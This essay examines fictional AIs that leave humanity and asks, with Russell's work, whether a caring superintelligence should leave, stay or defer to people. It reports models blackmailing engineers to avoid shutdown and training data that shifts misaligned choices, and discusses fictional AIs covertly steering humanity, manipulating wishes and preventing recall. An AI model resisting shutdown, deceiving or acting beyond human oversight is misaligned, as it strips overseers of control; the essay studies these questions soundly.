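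The galaxy without robots therefore begins with a robot's secret decision. Billions of people or their descendants will have to leave their home planet, and nobody asks them. Giskard may be right about the result, but this is an odd kind of withdrawal, because the plan to free humanity from robots requires a robot to let someone poison the Earth.

Googe's description of the Laws as simple and easy to enforce no longer fits. An engineer can check whether a robot has pushed someone off a roof, but nobody can check whether it has harmed humanity, because that depends on what happens over centuries and on what counts as a good life for a species. Giskard's brain fails over this question, and his makers could not have answered it any better.

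Unlike the First Law, the Zeroth Law allows a machine to leave, because the machine can weigh the suffering of some people against the long-run good of everyone. It allows secret control for the same reason. Suppose a robot fully accepts the dependence argument that open help weakens people. If it stays openly, they will depend on it. If it leaves, they will have to make an effort, but they may end up in a war or meet Campbell's aliens. If it stays in hiding, they will think they are on their own and make the effort anyway, while it prevents the worst. Hiding seems to avoid the main drawback of each of the other choices.

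A machine that guides people in secret takes away their say over their own future. Under the Zeroth Law, that loss matters only if the robot thinks it harms humanity, and a robot that has already decided to deceive everyone for their own good is unlikely to give it much weight. So once a machine can hide, the dependence argument gives it a reason to appear to leave rather than to actually leave.

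### Daneel on the Moon

Daneel chooses to hide. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the traveller Golan Trevize searches for Earth, which nearly everyone has forgotten. He finds it dead and radioactive, and he finds Daneel living inside the Moon, about twenty thousand years old and still at work. Daneel helped develop psychohistory, the mathematics used to predict the behaviour of whole societies in the Foundation books, and create Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share a single mind.

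The oldest robot in the Foundation galaxy has secretly influenced human history throughout, though people there believe they built their civilization without robots. They do without the everyday robot help that was supposed to weaken them, but a robot still has power over their future, which was the more serious objection to the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict". Calvin's Machines operated more openly, with offices and regional chiefs, and Byerley could ask one a question, even if it wouldn't answer.

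Daneel's long career also counts against the idea that people will be all right once a machine leaves. He has watched humans live without robots for 20,000 years, with better information than anyone else, and he still doesn't trust them to manage unsupervised. However devoted he is, he acts like a parent who moves out so that the children can learn independence, but has so little faith in the lesson that he secretly arranges their jobs and marriages for the rest of their lives.

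Daneel does leave one large decision to a human. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Trevize, who doesn't yet know that Daneel exists, has to choose between three futures for the galaxy: two different empires, or an extension of Gaia's shared mind to every living thing. He picks the shared mind and spends the next book trying to work out why. A human makes the final decision, but others have set up the choice, and he makes it for everybody else.

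The shared mind would also solve Daneel's old problem with the Zeroth Law, which is that "humanity" is an abstraction and a robot can't easily tell when it is harming one. If all the people in the galaxy were parts of a single organism, a robot could see whether that organism was hurt. So Daneel helps change humanity into something he can apply the law to. Any robot that has trouble applying a rule about people might be tempted to change the people, and those who might object would by then have been changed too.

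Asimov Reviews criticizes Daneel for not having the sense to switch himself off, as the Machines did. He has a good opportunity, because he is dying when Trevize meets him. He has replaced his brain several times, but it has become too complex to replace safely again. He plans instead to merge it with the brain of a child who has come to the Moon with Trevize, so that he can live long enough to see the shared mind established.

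## Are these endings evidence about AI?

Emad Mostaque predicts that AI will leave people, and the operating systems in *Her* do leave. How much the film supports his prediction depends on why Jonze had them go. Jonze says he was writing about a relationship, and Asimov removed his robots partly because he had already published stories without them. Neither reason concerns how a capable machine would behave. Almost any writer who puts a friendly superintelligence in a story comes under pressure to remove it, whatever they believe about AI.

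### Why writers need the machine gone

If a friendly superintelligence stays, the human characters have nothing decisive to do. Sending it away at the end is easier than making it weak from the start, because a weak machine couldn't do anything impressive. Even Asimov, whose robot Daneel steers history for twenty thousand years, brings in a human to choose the galaxy's future.

A departure also gives the writer a clear ending, as a death or a wedding does. If Samantha stayed, she and Theodore would keep talking, and the story would have no natural place to stop. A careful machine might instead do a little less each year for forty years, but that would be very hard to film. Asimov never wrote a scene in which the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" leave, though they probably withdrew gradually in roughly this way.

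Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film about humankind suddenly going extinct without warning. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A friendly superintelligence that stays for three centuries and does its job well would be wonderful to live with, but it would also make a dull story, because it offers hardly any plot. Banks wrote ten books about machines that stay, but he set much of the action at the edges of the Culture or beyond, among people the Minds don't look after.

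The result is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when a sample includes only some kinds of case. Few stories without active human heroes get written, published or filmed. Someone who knew AI only from fiction would conclude that friendly machines rarely stay and work quietly, even if nearly all of them would.

### A mind too clever to write

Early in his career, Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, but he once sent Campbell something similar. In Vinge's account, reprinted on the reference page *Vinge law*, the rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

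Vinge took this to mean that writers should keep their superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children, in disguise, or once they are senile. A departure ending moves the character offstage when it becomes hardest to write. Samantha leaves soon after the upgrade that puts her beyond Theodore's understanding, so Jonze has to write only a few minutes of her after that change, and Lem writes no dialogue for Honest Annie at all.

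Yudkowsky calls this lesson Vinge's Law, that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. To know what a much cleverer character would do, the author would have to be that clever too. *Vinge law* lists some ways to cheat. An author can plant the solution to a problem several chapters before the character needs it, or declare that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven points out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks make a character look clever without producing any thought that was beyond the author.

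Vinge told an interviewer for Strange Horizons that in hard science fiction, you can often see where the author has added something to keep the background of the story intelligible. He did this in his "Zones of Thought" novels, where the maximum possible intelligence of any mind, including an AI, falls as the mind gets closer to the centre of the galaxy. Subliming serves a similar purpose in Banks's novels.

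Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly, because he published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945. But a writer can describe a rocket without being able to build one, since readers only need to see it take off. To show a superintelligence's advice, the writer has to write the advice itself. Campbell was therefore right that nobody can write out such a mind's reasoning, but wrong if he meant that nobody can write *about* one, as Lem did by describing how people react to Golem.

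If writers can't portray a mind far beyond their own, they will tend to remove it from the story whether or not a real one would leave.

### Older helpers who leave

Writers also have many models for this ending that predate AI. In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the wizard Gandalf guides four hobbits through a war, then declines to go home with them, though he suspects trouble there. He tells them to settle it themselves, because that is what they were trained for. They find a gang of ruffians in charge and drive them out. Gandalf acts on a version of the dependence argument, but he waits until his pupils are ready, whereas Campbell's Machine never checks whether people are ready before it leaves.

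Tolkien's elves leave because their rings lose their power when the enemy's ring is destroyed, and the places they have preserved begin to fade. They sail to a land in the West that ordinary humans can't reach. Their departure begins an age of human rule, but they don't leave for humanity's sake. Samantha is more like the elves than like Gandalf, since Theodore's new start is a side effect of her going somewhere he can't follow.

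The idea also appears in religion. The sixteenth-century Jewish mystic Isaac Luria taught that God was infinite and filled everything, so he first had to contract, in Hebrew *tzimtzum*, to make room for a world. Similar reasoning makes it seem natural that people can't be free while a nearly all-powerful machine is around. But Luria's God withdraws before there are any people, so nobody loses help they have come to rely on.

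None of these patterns originated with computers. An ending that borrows one feels right because readers have met it before, and that feeling is easy to mistake for a sense that a superintelligence really would leave.

### Metaphors, forecasts and thought experiments

The political scientist Isabella Hermann argues that people take the AI in science fiction too literally. Writers make their machines humanlike and independent to create drama for a human audience, regardless of what real technology can do. She thinks it is better to read these machines as dramatic devices and metaphors, usually for something human or political. Reading them as forecasts also distracts from what existing systems do, such as helping companies and governments watch people or discriminate against them.

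Her view fits the film *Her*, which works well as a story about divorce. It fits *Golem XIV* less well, because Lem held many of Golem's opinions himself and argued for them outside the book. A metaphor can also turn out to be right about AI, but then the reasons for believing it must come from outside the story.

Yudkowsky's objection to using stories as forecasts goes further, because it would apply even to a writer who tried hard to be accurate. A forecaster can spread probability over several outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one, even if the characters don't know which it is. Yudkowsky makes fun of the idea of not picking with a scene in which a hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

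A story also makes one very specific possibility more prominent than it deserves to be. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the work in answering a hard question goes into finding the possibilities worth considering, and that someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work. In a typical departure ending, people build a superintelligence, it turns out friendly, it decides to leave, all others of its kind go too, and nobody builds another. If each of these had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%, but watching them happen on screen makes them feel like a single, simple event.

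Yudkowsky admits he has made the mistake himself. In an argument about brain implants, someone pointed out that Tunç Blumenthal, a technologically advanced traveller in one of Vinge's novels, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized what he was saying. Tunç never existed, so he couldn't be an example of anything. They could properly cite only Vinge's decision to write him that way, which may or may not have reflected Vinge's best guess about the future.

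Sarah Dillon, one of the leaders of the AI Narratives project at the University of Cambridge, describes science fiction as a large body of thought experiments about what might happen with AI. She calls them "an important dataset" and says nobody should dismiss them just because they are fiction.

Dillon is right about thought experiments. Campbell's "The Machine" helps identify what the dependence argument has to assume, and Banks's Chelgrians show that rulers could leave the physical world and keep their power. Neither point depends on how likely the story is. A physicist can likewise learn from imagining a ride on a beam of light without expecting it to happen.

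The word "dataset" is harder to defend, because stories are good data about what people hope and fear but contain no observations of a superintelligence. People sometimes miss this distinction. Dillon's colleague Kanta Dihal finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report cited the Laws of Robotics, which Asimov invented to cause trouble in his plots.

### What one ending is worth

On Yudkowsky's account, a writer's choice of ending can still be some evidence about AI. The strength of that evidence depends on how often writers would choose the same ending if the truth about AI were different.

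Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that in a world where aligned systems really would leave, 30% of stories about friendly AI end with a departure. Writers in that world have some insight into AI, but they mostly follow the demands of plot. In a world where aligned systems would stay, the demands of plot are the same, so 27% of the stories still end that way. Someone who starts with even odds between the two worlds and then reads one story with a departure ending should update to:

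0.5 × 0.30 ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.53

The reader has gone from 50% to about 53%. Someone who started at 3% would reach only about 3.3%. The ratio of 30% to 27% matters much more than the percentages themselves. If writers had no insight, those two percentages would be equal and the ending would not be evidence.

Ten such stories would raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 74% if each writer had reached the ending independently. But writers read one another, and Campbell edited Asimov. If nine of the ten copied the first, the estimate should stay at 53%.

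How the reader found the stories also matters. In either world, a fan who searches for stories in which the machine leaves will find only those, so even a long list is not evidence for one world over the other.

### Two attempts to count

A proper sample of stories would at least show how common departures are. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with Japanese critics and writers to choose 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. They recorded 20 factors for each, including its name, country, tasks and source of energy. Nine were qualities they could score to compare the machines, such as friendliness, consciousness, ability to learn and resemblance to a human body.

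They sorted the machines into four groups. The largest was 46 humanlike characters, such as Astro Boy. Another 26 were "buddies" that work alongside people but don't look like them, such as the spaceship computer HAL 9000. There were 25 "infrastructure" AIs, which are highly networked and often run facilities, and 18 simple machines with little language or awareness.

The infrastructure group most resembles the superintelligences in departure endings. On scales from 0 to 1, its members average 0.79 for generality, the highest of the four groups, and 0.82 for friendliness, although Skynet from *The Terminator* is one of them. Their average publication date, 1994, is also the latest. So the sample contains a good number of friendly, capable machines whose fate writers would have had to decide by the end of the story.

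None of the 20 factors that Osawa and colleagues recorded for each AI covers how the story ends or whether the AI leaves. Adding such a factor wouldn't have produced a reliable count of departures, because the researchers wanted a varied sample. Where several AIs were similar, they kept the original, so a hundred imitations of the same departure could have counted as one. They also note that the sample leans heavily towards Japan and the United States, and they present it as a guide to how people imagine AI, not as a forecast.

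In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) covered a much wider range of works. They asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, and got 824, including 95 scientific books. They then had the model list the key decisions in each work from memory, describe each situation without the characters' names, and generate alternative actions, both good and bad. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

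The researchers tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51 questions from six works, a small part of this collection. Three people judged whether each answer was desirable, and the main results use the 189 answers on which they all agreed. The raters approved of only 21.2% of the decisions the fictional machines made. Gemini agreed with the raters on 79.4% of answers, and on as many as 95.8% when the prompt included a "constitution", or list of rules. The highest-scoring constitution was Asimov's Three Laws after Gemini had amended them once.

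The comparison is less flattering to Gemini than it looks. The six works include *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *R.U.R.*, the play in which robots wipe out humanity, so the fictional machines were bound to do badly. Gemini was also only grading options on a list, while Skynet was carrying out its decisions. A model wrote the questions from memory, and some of them contain errors about the stories. In one question, Skynet attacks to protect life on the planet, but in the film it sees humans as a threat to itself.

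Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but still argue that an AI with broad abilities will have common sense, so it is unlikely to destroy the world by misunderstanding an order to make paperclips. That may be true, but a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. Lem's Golem, for example, understands the Pentagon's orders perfectly but finds them uninteresting.

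A question based on *Her* would have the same gap. It might describe an assistant that has outgrown its user and offer three options: leave, stay, or leave a copy behind. If the raters disliked the first option and the model marked it as undesirable, the model would score well. That score would show that the model could identify what people wanted from an assistant in that position, but not what it would do after years of growth, when people could no longer follow what it was doing.

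Neither study counts departures, so the illustration cannot use real figures from them. Even a perfect count would give only the share of stories that end in departure in the actual world. The calculation also needs the share in a world where the truth about AI is different, and no one can sample that world.

### When AI learns from the stories

Language models learn from huge collections of text that include a lot of fiction. Dillon asked which novels people would choose to "teach" AI morality, and by 2026 several groups of researchers were testing whether the choice matters. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) finds that fiction significantly affects how language models generate characters for people to interact with. An assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is also a kind of character that its makers train a model to play.

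In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, varying the training text about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this to 31%. When about 1% of the text consisted of extra documents about AIs behaving well in similar situations, the rate fell to 9%. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly instead raised the rate to 51%.

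The increase to 51% didn't carry over to questions on topics the extra documents hadn't covered. Once every model had received the same further training as an assistant, the one given extra bad examples behaved better than the one given ordinary text, so these results don't mean that dark stories simply make AI behave badly. The good examples had a much more lasting effect.

In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron describes a collection of 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell old plots with a helpful AI companion added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* whose companion "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 stories of this kind and, separately, about 29,000 stories about a virtuous invented being. Used alone, both sets worked far less well than the documents written for the scenarios. The researchers suggest that one reason is that novels spend most of their words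 on scenery and other characters. They also think a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story like *Huckleberry Finn* to a decision about its own shutdown.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had more success with stories. In tests, its older models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that Claude mistook such a test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do, an expectation it had most likely picked up from science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation.

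Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about AIs that follow the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on them significantly reduced misaligned behaviour in the tests. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The contrast with the *Huckleberry Finn* experiment may be because Anthropic's models are far more capable, or because its stories were written to show particular principles in action. Tice and colleagues trained models of only one size, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

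Stories can affect a model's behavior even when they aren't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After the training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user was rude, up from less than 1%, and in none where the user stayed polite. In another experiment, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work. A different model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks after reading these stories.

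Models in the *Story Imprinting* experiments learned more from characters who resembled the assistant, so they copied a polite helper's odd habits more often than a dismissive helper's. If this also applies to departures, Samantha should influence an assistant more than Golem, who gives lectures and doesn't care whether anyone benefits. A kind human teacher who leaves for the students' own good might have more influence than either.

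None of these experiments uses departure stories. Someone could train one copy of a model on stories in which a devoted helper leaves and another on the same stories with the helper staying, then ask both for help with a long project. The first copy might imitate the departure by telling people that they would be better off managing alone. The stories in the existing experiments were also concentrated in small training sets, whereas *Her* is one film among billions of pages, so its effect on a real assistant may be too small to measure.

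If departure stories had this effect, they would make the ending more likely without being evidence for it in Yudkowsky's sense, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. This would be true even if Jonze knew nothing about AI. A company that didn't want its assistant to learn from Samantha could follow Aaron's example and order five thousand novels in which the helper stays.

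## Would an AI that cared about people leave them?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has described an ending in which the AI leaves as something that could really happen. In an interview with Steven Bartlett, The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he considers superintelligent machines that do their best to work out what people want and bring it about. If people couldn't flourish alongside even those machines, he says, "those machines will actually disappear", because that would be the best thing for us. He adds that they might stay available for a real emergency, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, and compares them to parents who at some point tell a child to tie their own shoelaces.

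Plot can't explain Russell's answer, because he isn't writing a novel. But his claim is conditional, and he tells Bartlett he hopes for "some happy medium" in which the machines stay and life still has challenges. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes him as saying that people might "coexist indefinitely and even flourish" with AI if its makers build in safety from the beginning. A caring machine would have a reason to leave only if its presence harmed people in a way it couldn't avoid by behaving differently.

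### What constant help takes away

The best case for leaving is that people could object to the machine running everything even if its advice were always right and nobody forgot how to do anything. An adult whose parents had chosen their job, home and spouse would have reason to complain even if the parents had chosen well. This argument doesn't rely on Campbell's claim that help makes people weak.

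A promise not to interfere wouldn't fully meet this objection, because nobody could stop a superintelligence from breaking it. Some political philosophers call this domination, living under a power that could interfere whenever it liked, even if it never does. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. On this view, people who live alongside a gentle superintelligence become free only when it goes somewhere it can't easily return from.

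Constant help might also make achievement pointless. Bartlett and Russell discuss climbing Everest, where a climber doesn't want a helicopter ride to the top. But people still climb mountains even though helicopters exist. Chess is an even closer comparison. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and anyone can run a program on their phone that plays better than the world champion, but people still enjoy the game.

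Climbing and chess would still be worth doing with a superintelligence around, because their results matter mainly to the people taking part. But if a machine could supply a cure for a cancer this afternoon, a researcher who insisted on spending twenty years finding it herself would be letting patients die for her own satisfaction. People who could always call on a superintelligence would therefore keep their games but lose many of their serious projects. If it left, curing cancer would once more be worth a lifetime's work, but only because people would be dying of it.

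The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks even the games could lose their point. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he imagines a world that has solved all its practical problems. Paid work disappears first. Then leisure begins to look pointless too, because a pill can give people the body they would have got from exercise, and a machine can put knowledge into their brains without study. Bostrom doesn't conclude from this that the machines should leave, because he thinks people could adopt goals that count only if they reach them by their own efforts, much as a marathon runner gets no credit for taking a taxi to the finish line.

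Some serious work would survive as well. Russell thinks people find purpose mainly in being useful to others, and he mentions the volunteers who keep dying patients company in hospices. No machine, however capable, can provide human company to a patient who wants it. Russell expects this kind of work between people to become much more important.

### Nobody can describe it

Russell still doubts that coexistence would go well, largely because nobody has been able to tell him what it would look like. He says he has asked hundreds of AI researchers, economists, futurists and science fiction writers to describe a world where AI can do all human work and where they would want their children to live, without success. Bartlett suggests live entertainment, retreats and podcasts, which Russell says feels a little like a cruise ship. Russell recommends Banks's Culture novels, but estimates that only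 0.001% of the people in them have a real purpose. In Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell wonders why people in such a world would get out of bed or go to school.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because novelists were never likely to help Russell. As he says himself, a utopia gives them no plot. He also imagines a science fiction writer ten thousand years ago telling fellow hunter-gatherers that people will one day travel for miles to a giant windowless box, do the same thing thousands of times, and go home, every day until they die. The audience thinks this is nuts. Russell tells the story to show how awful much modern work is, but it also shows how badly people picture their descendants' lives, including the contented ones.

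### Tying your own shoelaces

Russell's other worry is that people will stop learning. NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* reports that he described a vicious cycle in which people think less, get worse at it, then hand over more of their thinking to machines. He told CNN (2023) that losing "the incentive to learn" would be "another form of catastrophe".

In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell explains how this might happen. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or ten years each for a hundred billion people. They did it because society would have collapsed otherwise. Societies also reward learning with grades, praise and Nobel prizes, but Russell suspects they do so mostly because learning is useful. He thinks these customs might decay very quickly once learning had no practical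 use. This is more plausible than the biological decline in Campbell's sequels because it doesn't require genetic change.

But Russell's remedy in that interview is for the machine to stay and sometimes refuse to help. He wants machines whose only purpose is to realize human preferences, and in the long run people prefer not to be feeble. So a properly designed machine would refuse to tie their shoelaces when they needed to do it themselves. He makes a similar point about schools in an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR. According to ERR's *TI pioneer*, he thinks a really useful machine tutor should motivate children and take account of how each of them learns, rather than simply hand out answers.

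A tutor like that helps a child more than having no tutor would. If only some kinds of help make people dependent, a machine can stop giving those and keep giving the rest. This undermines the dependence argument's premise that nothing milder than leaving would work.

Refusing to help adults is harder to justify than refusing to help children. Bartlett imagines asking a godlike butler to fetch his car keys from upstairs, and the butler refusing because Bartlett's muscles would waste away. Most people would find such a butler insufferable. A parent can overrule a small child because the child doesn't yet understand what is at stake, but Bartlett already knows that climbing stairs is good for him.

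A machine could avoid this by letting people decide in advance which kinds of help they don't want, as someone giving up smoking might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 similarly accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may just want the code, but they probably need a different sort of answer if they have said they want to become a better programmer.

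### Three arrangements compared

Invented numbers can show what the case for leaving depends on. Suppose the machine's help gives people 10 units of benefit a year, and their dependence on it does them 4 units of harm. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 500 units of harm, and that the machine would prevent it. Without that protection, people would suffer an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5 more units of harm a year.

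The machine could stay and help with everything, stay but act only in emergencies, or leave:

| Arrangement | Everyday help | Dependence | Expected disasters | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full presence | +10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Emergency-only presence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Emergency-only presence is better than full presence only if the harm from dependence exceeds 10 a year, and departure is better than full presence only if that harm exceeds 15. But greater harm from dependence can't make departure better than emergency-only presence, because both arrangements end everyday help and only emergency-only presence stops the asteroid. Departure is better than emergency-only presence only if the harm from merely knowing that rescue is available exceeds 5 a year.

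People who live near a fire station don't seem to feel that it makes their lives meaningless. But a fire brigade answers to the town, while a superintelligence would decide for itself when to step in, which is what bothers people who worry about domination. They could also argue that a species that can't fail isn't really in charge of its future, just as a bank that the government will always rescue isn't really taking risks.

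These are fair points, but the protection is worth a lot. If the chance of a disaster is 1% each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. People would have to value being on their own very highly to accept that risk. Leaving would be much easier to defend in a safer world. If the yearly chance were only 0.1%, the protection would be worth just 0.5 a year.

The best arrangement may be one that the table leaves out. Suppose that a fifth of the machine's help, perhaps doing children's homework and making people's decisions for them, causes three-quarters of the dependence. If the machine stopped giving only that fifth, its remaining help would be worth 8 a year and the remaining dependence would do 1 a year in harm, for a net benefit of 7. That is better than full presence, and people would still have the medicine.

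Emergency-only presence would also be difficult to maintain, because someone has to decide what counts as an emergency. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If the machine would stop an asteroid from killing that many, it is hard to see why it should ignore cancer. But if it treats cancer as an emergency, it will probably have to do the same for heart disease and war, and it will soon be fully present again. Russell avoids this difficulty by limiting rescue to threats to the species, but under that rule the machine would let people die of cancers it could cure.

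The table covers only what happens to people. If the AI has interests of its own, staying might be a burden for it, though if Kurzweil's objection to the ending of *Her* is right, keeping people company would take very little of its capacity. Russell told 80,000 Hours that if machines really have experiences, we may not be able to go ahead with building them at all, because people need to keep control and that could mean inflicting unlimited suffering. The host, Robert Wiblin, suggested making machines that are extremely happy whenever they satisfy people. Russell objected that we wouldn't want to give human beings drugs that made them happy to be our servants forever. The kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky proposes, which has no experiences, would avoid this problem.

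### Nannies, gods and gatekeepers

Several writers have proposed or imagined arrangements between staying fully involved and leaving. In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide powers of surveillance and enforcement. It would keep people from destroying themselves until they understood how to build something more powerful safely. Its designers would make it very reluctant to change its own goals, or to do anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to give up control within 200 years.

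A fixed end date has advantages over a sudden farewell. People know from the start that the help will stop, and can decide how to use the time. The machine also can't put off leaving because it thinks people still need looking after. But people would have to set the date before they had any experience of living with the machine. And when Goertzel's Nanny steps down, it hands over to a more intelligent AI, so people would still have a guardian rather than become independent.

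The physicist Max Tegmark describes about a dozen possible outcomes of the race to superintelligence in *Life 3.0* (2017). In one, a nearly all-powerful AI looks after people while preserving their feeling that they control their own lives. It stays so well hidden that many of them doubt it exists. Tegmark calls this AI a "protector god". Asimov's Daneel plays a similar role.

In the table's terms, a hidden protector prevents disasters and avoids the drawback of people knowing that rescue is available. But it has to let some floods and epidemics happen, or people would notice it, so some people die to preserve everyone else's sense of independence. The protector also still dominates people, even though they don't know it exists.

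Tegmark's "gatekeeper" is more modest. It exists to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and it interferes in human affairs as little as that job allows. People run their own lives with the help of less capable machines, and curing diseases is left to them. The drawback is that some kinds of technology remain forever out of reach, even if people later become wise enough to use them. A gatekeeper is a form of emergency-only presence that responds to a single, fairly clear emergency, so it doesn't have to decide whether cancer counts as one. It also wouldn't do anything about the asteroid unless its makers had included that in its job.

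### Who gets to decide?

So far, the AI has been the one weighing whether to leave. It could judge this correctly and still have no right to act on its judgment, because the independence at stake belongs to the people affected, and they might disagree about what it is worth.

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a powerful machine a fixed objective, because people can't state what they want without leaving something out. He compares them to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. 80,000 Hours describes his alternative approach to building safe AI as three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is how people behave.

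Russell calls the resulting mathematical problem an assistance game, in which the machine tries to get people what they want while still finding out what that is. In a talk, *AI* (Russell, 2024), he says that machines that solve this game will defer to people and change only the parts of the world they are sure people want changed. In his example for Bartlett, a machine that doesn't know what colour people want the sky to be should leave it alone, unless it finds out that they want it purple with green stripes.

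Once a superintelligence is running the hospitals and growing the food, leaving is no longer a cautious way to avoid interfering, because its disappearance would greatly change people's lives. By Russell's own principles, it shouldn't leave unless it is sure that people want it to. He describes his machines as disappearing because it is best for us, but he leaves out the step where they find out whether we agree.

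Another set of invented numbers shows why asking is worth the trouble. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 70% chance that people would prefer, after thinking it over, to live without it. If so, leaving is worth 10. If not, and it can't come back, leaving costs 100. Staying is worth 0. The value of leaving at once is:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23

Now suppose that asking people costs 1 in time and effort and gets a reliable answer. The machine then leaves only if they want it to, so asking is worth:

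0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

The machine would have to be more than 99% sure of what people wanted before it made sense to leave without asking. If it could come back, so that a mistake did only 5 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 80%. It could also leave for a month as a trial and let people vote on whether to have it back, though none of the machines in these stories tries this.

According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell thinks machines will never know exactly what we want. He also thinks it is wrong to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run by itself.

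A machine with a fixed objective would have no reason to ask people whether they wanted it to leave. If one told to maximize human independence left and people begged it to stay, it would treat their begging as further evidence of how dependent they had become. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes Russell's view that anything with a definite objective will act as if it also has instrumental goals. For this machine, one such goal would be to stop people from calling it back. Campbell's Machine behaves much like this, leaving without consulting anyone.

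### Can people give a good answer?

The sums hold only if asking people gets a reliable answer, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Billions of people won't agree. A majority might vote to send the machine away even though a minority would die without it, and people who aren't born yet can't vote. Russell acknowledges that his approach still has to deal with there being many humans, and he doesn't claim to have solved that problem.

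People also behave in ways that contradict what they say. Somebody might ask the machine for help forty times a day and still vote for it to leave. Russell's third principle makes behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences, and behaviour includes the vote as well as the requests. Only a crude reading would let the forty requests outweigh the vote. A smoker who buys cigarettes every morning but signs up for a quitting course every January gives evidence of two different wishes, and a machine would have to work out which to serve.

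An AI could also change people's wishes instead of finding out what they are. In the 80,000 Hours episode, Wiblin explains Russell's concern about video recommendations. A system that aims to keep people watching may learn to push them towards more extreme opinions, which make their next choice easier to predict. Russell tells Bartlett about stories in which helpful robots perform a small brain operation on anyone who doesn't like being helped, so that they do. A machine that wanted to leave could change people's wishes more subtly, by letting its help get slightly worse each year until everyone wanted it to go. It could then cite their vote to justify leaving.

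The most serious difficulty is that dependence on AI might damage people's ability to judge whether that dependence is good for them. Wiblin asks how children who never need to do anything would become sharp and informed enough to know what they really want AI to do. Gardels quotes Russell on a species of sloth that seems to have become addicted to something like Valium in its food and no longer bothers to breed. Russell is discussing why companies race to build dangerous AI, but the example fits dependence better, because an addicted sloth would presumably choose to keep the food.

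If people were in that condition, a caring machine would have a reason to override them. Doctors occasionally treat patients against their will, but they have to convince other people that the patient can't decide, and courts and colleagues can check their judgement. If a superintelligence declared the whole human race unfit to decide, there would be nobody left for it to convince or to check its judgement. It would be better for people to have the discussion early, while they can still think for themselves, and to repeat it every few years. Goertzel's end date might work well as the latest date for such a review.

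### Dismissing a machine that won't resign

Russell's machines would also ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. Wladawsky-Berger quotes him as saying that they will do this "precisely because they want to avoid" doing whatever would give people a reason to switch them off. If a machine is unsure whether it is helping, it can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it may not be. It would have no reason to do so if it were certain it was doing good.

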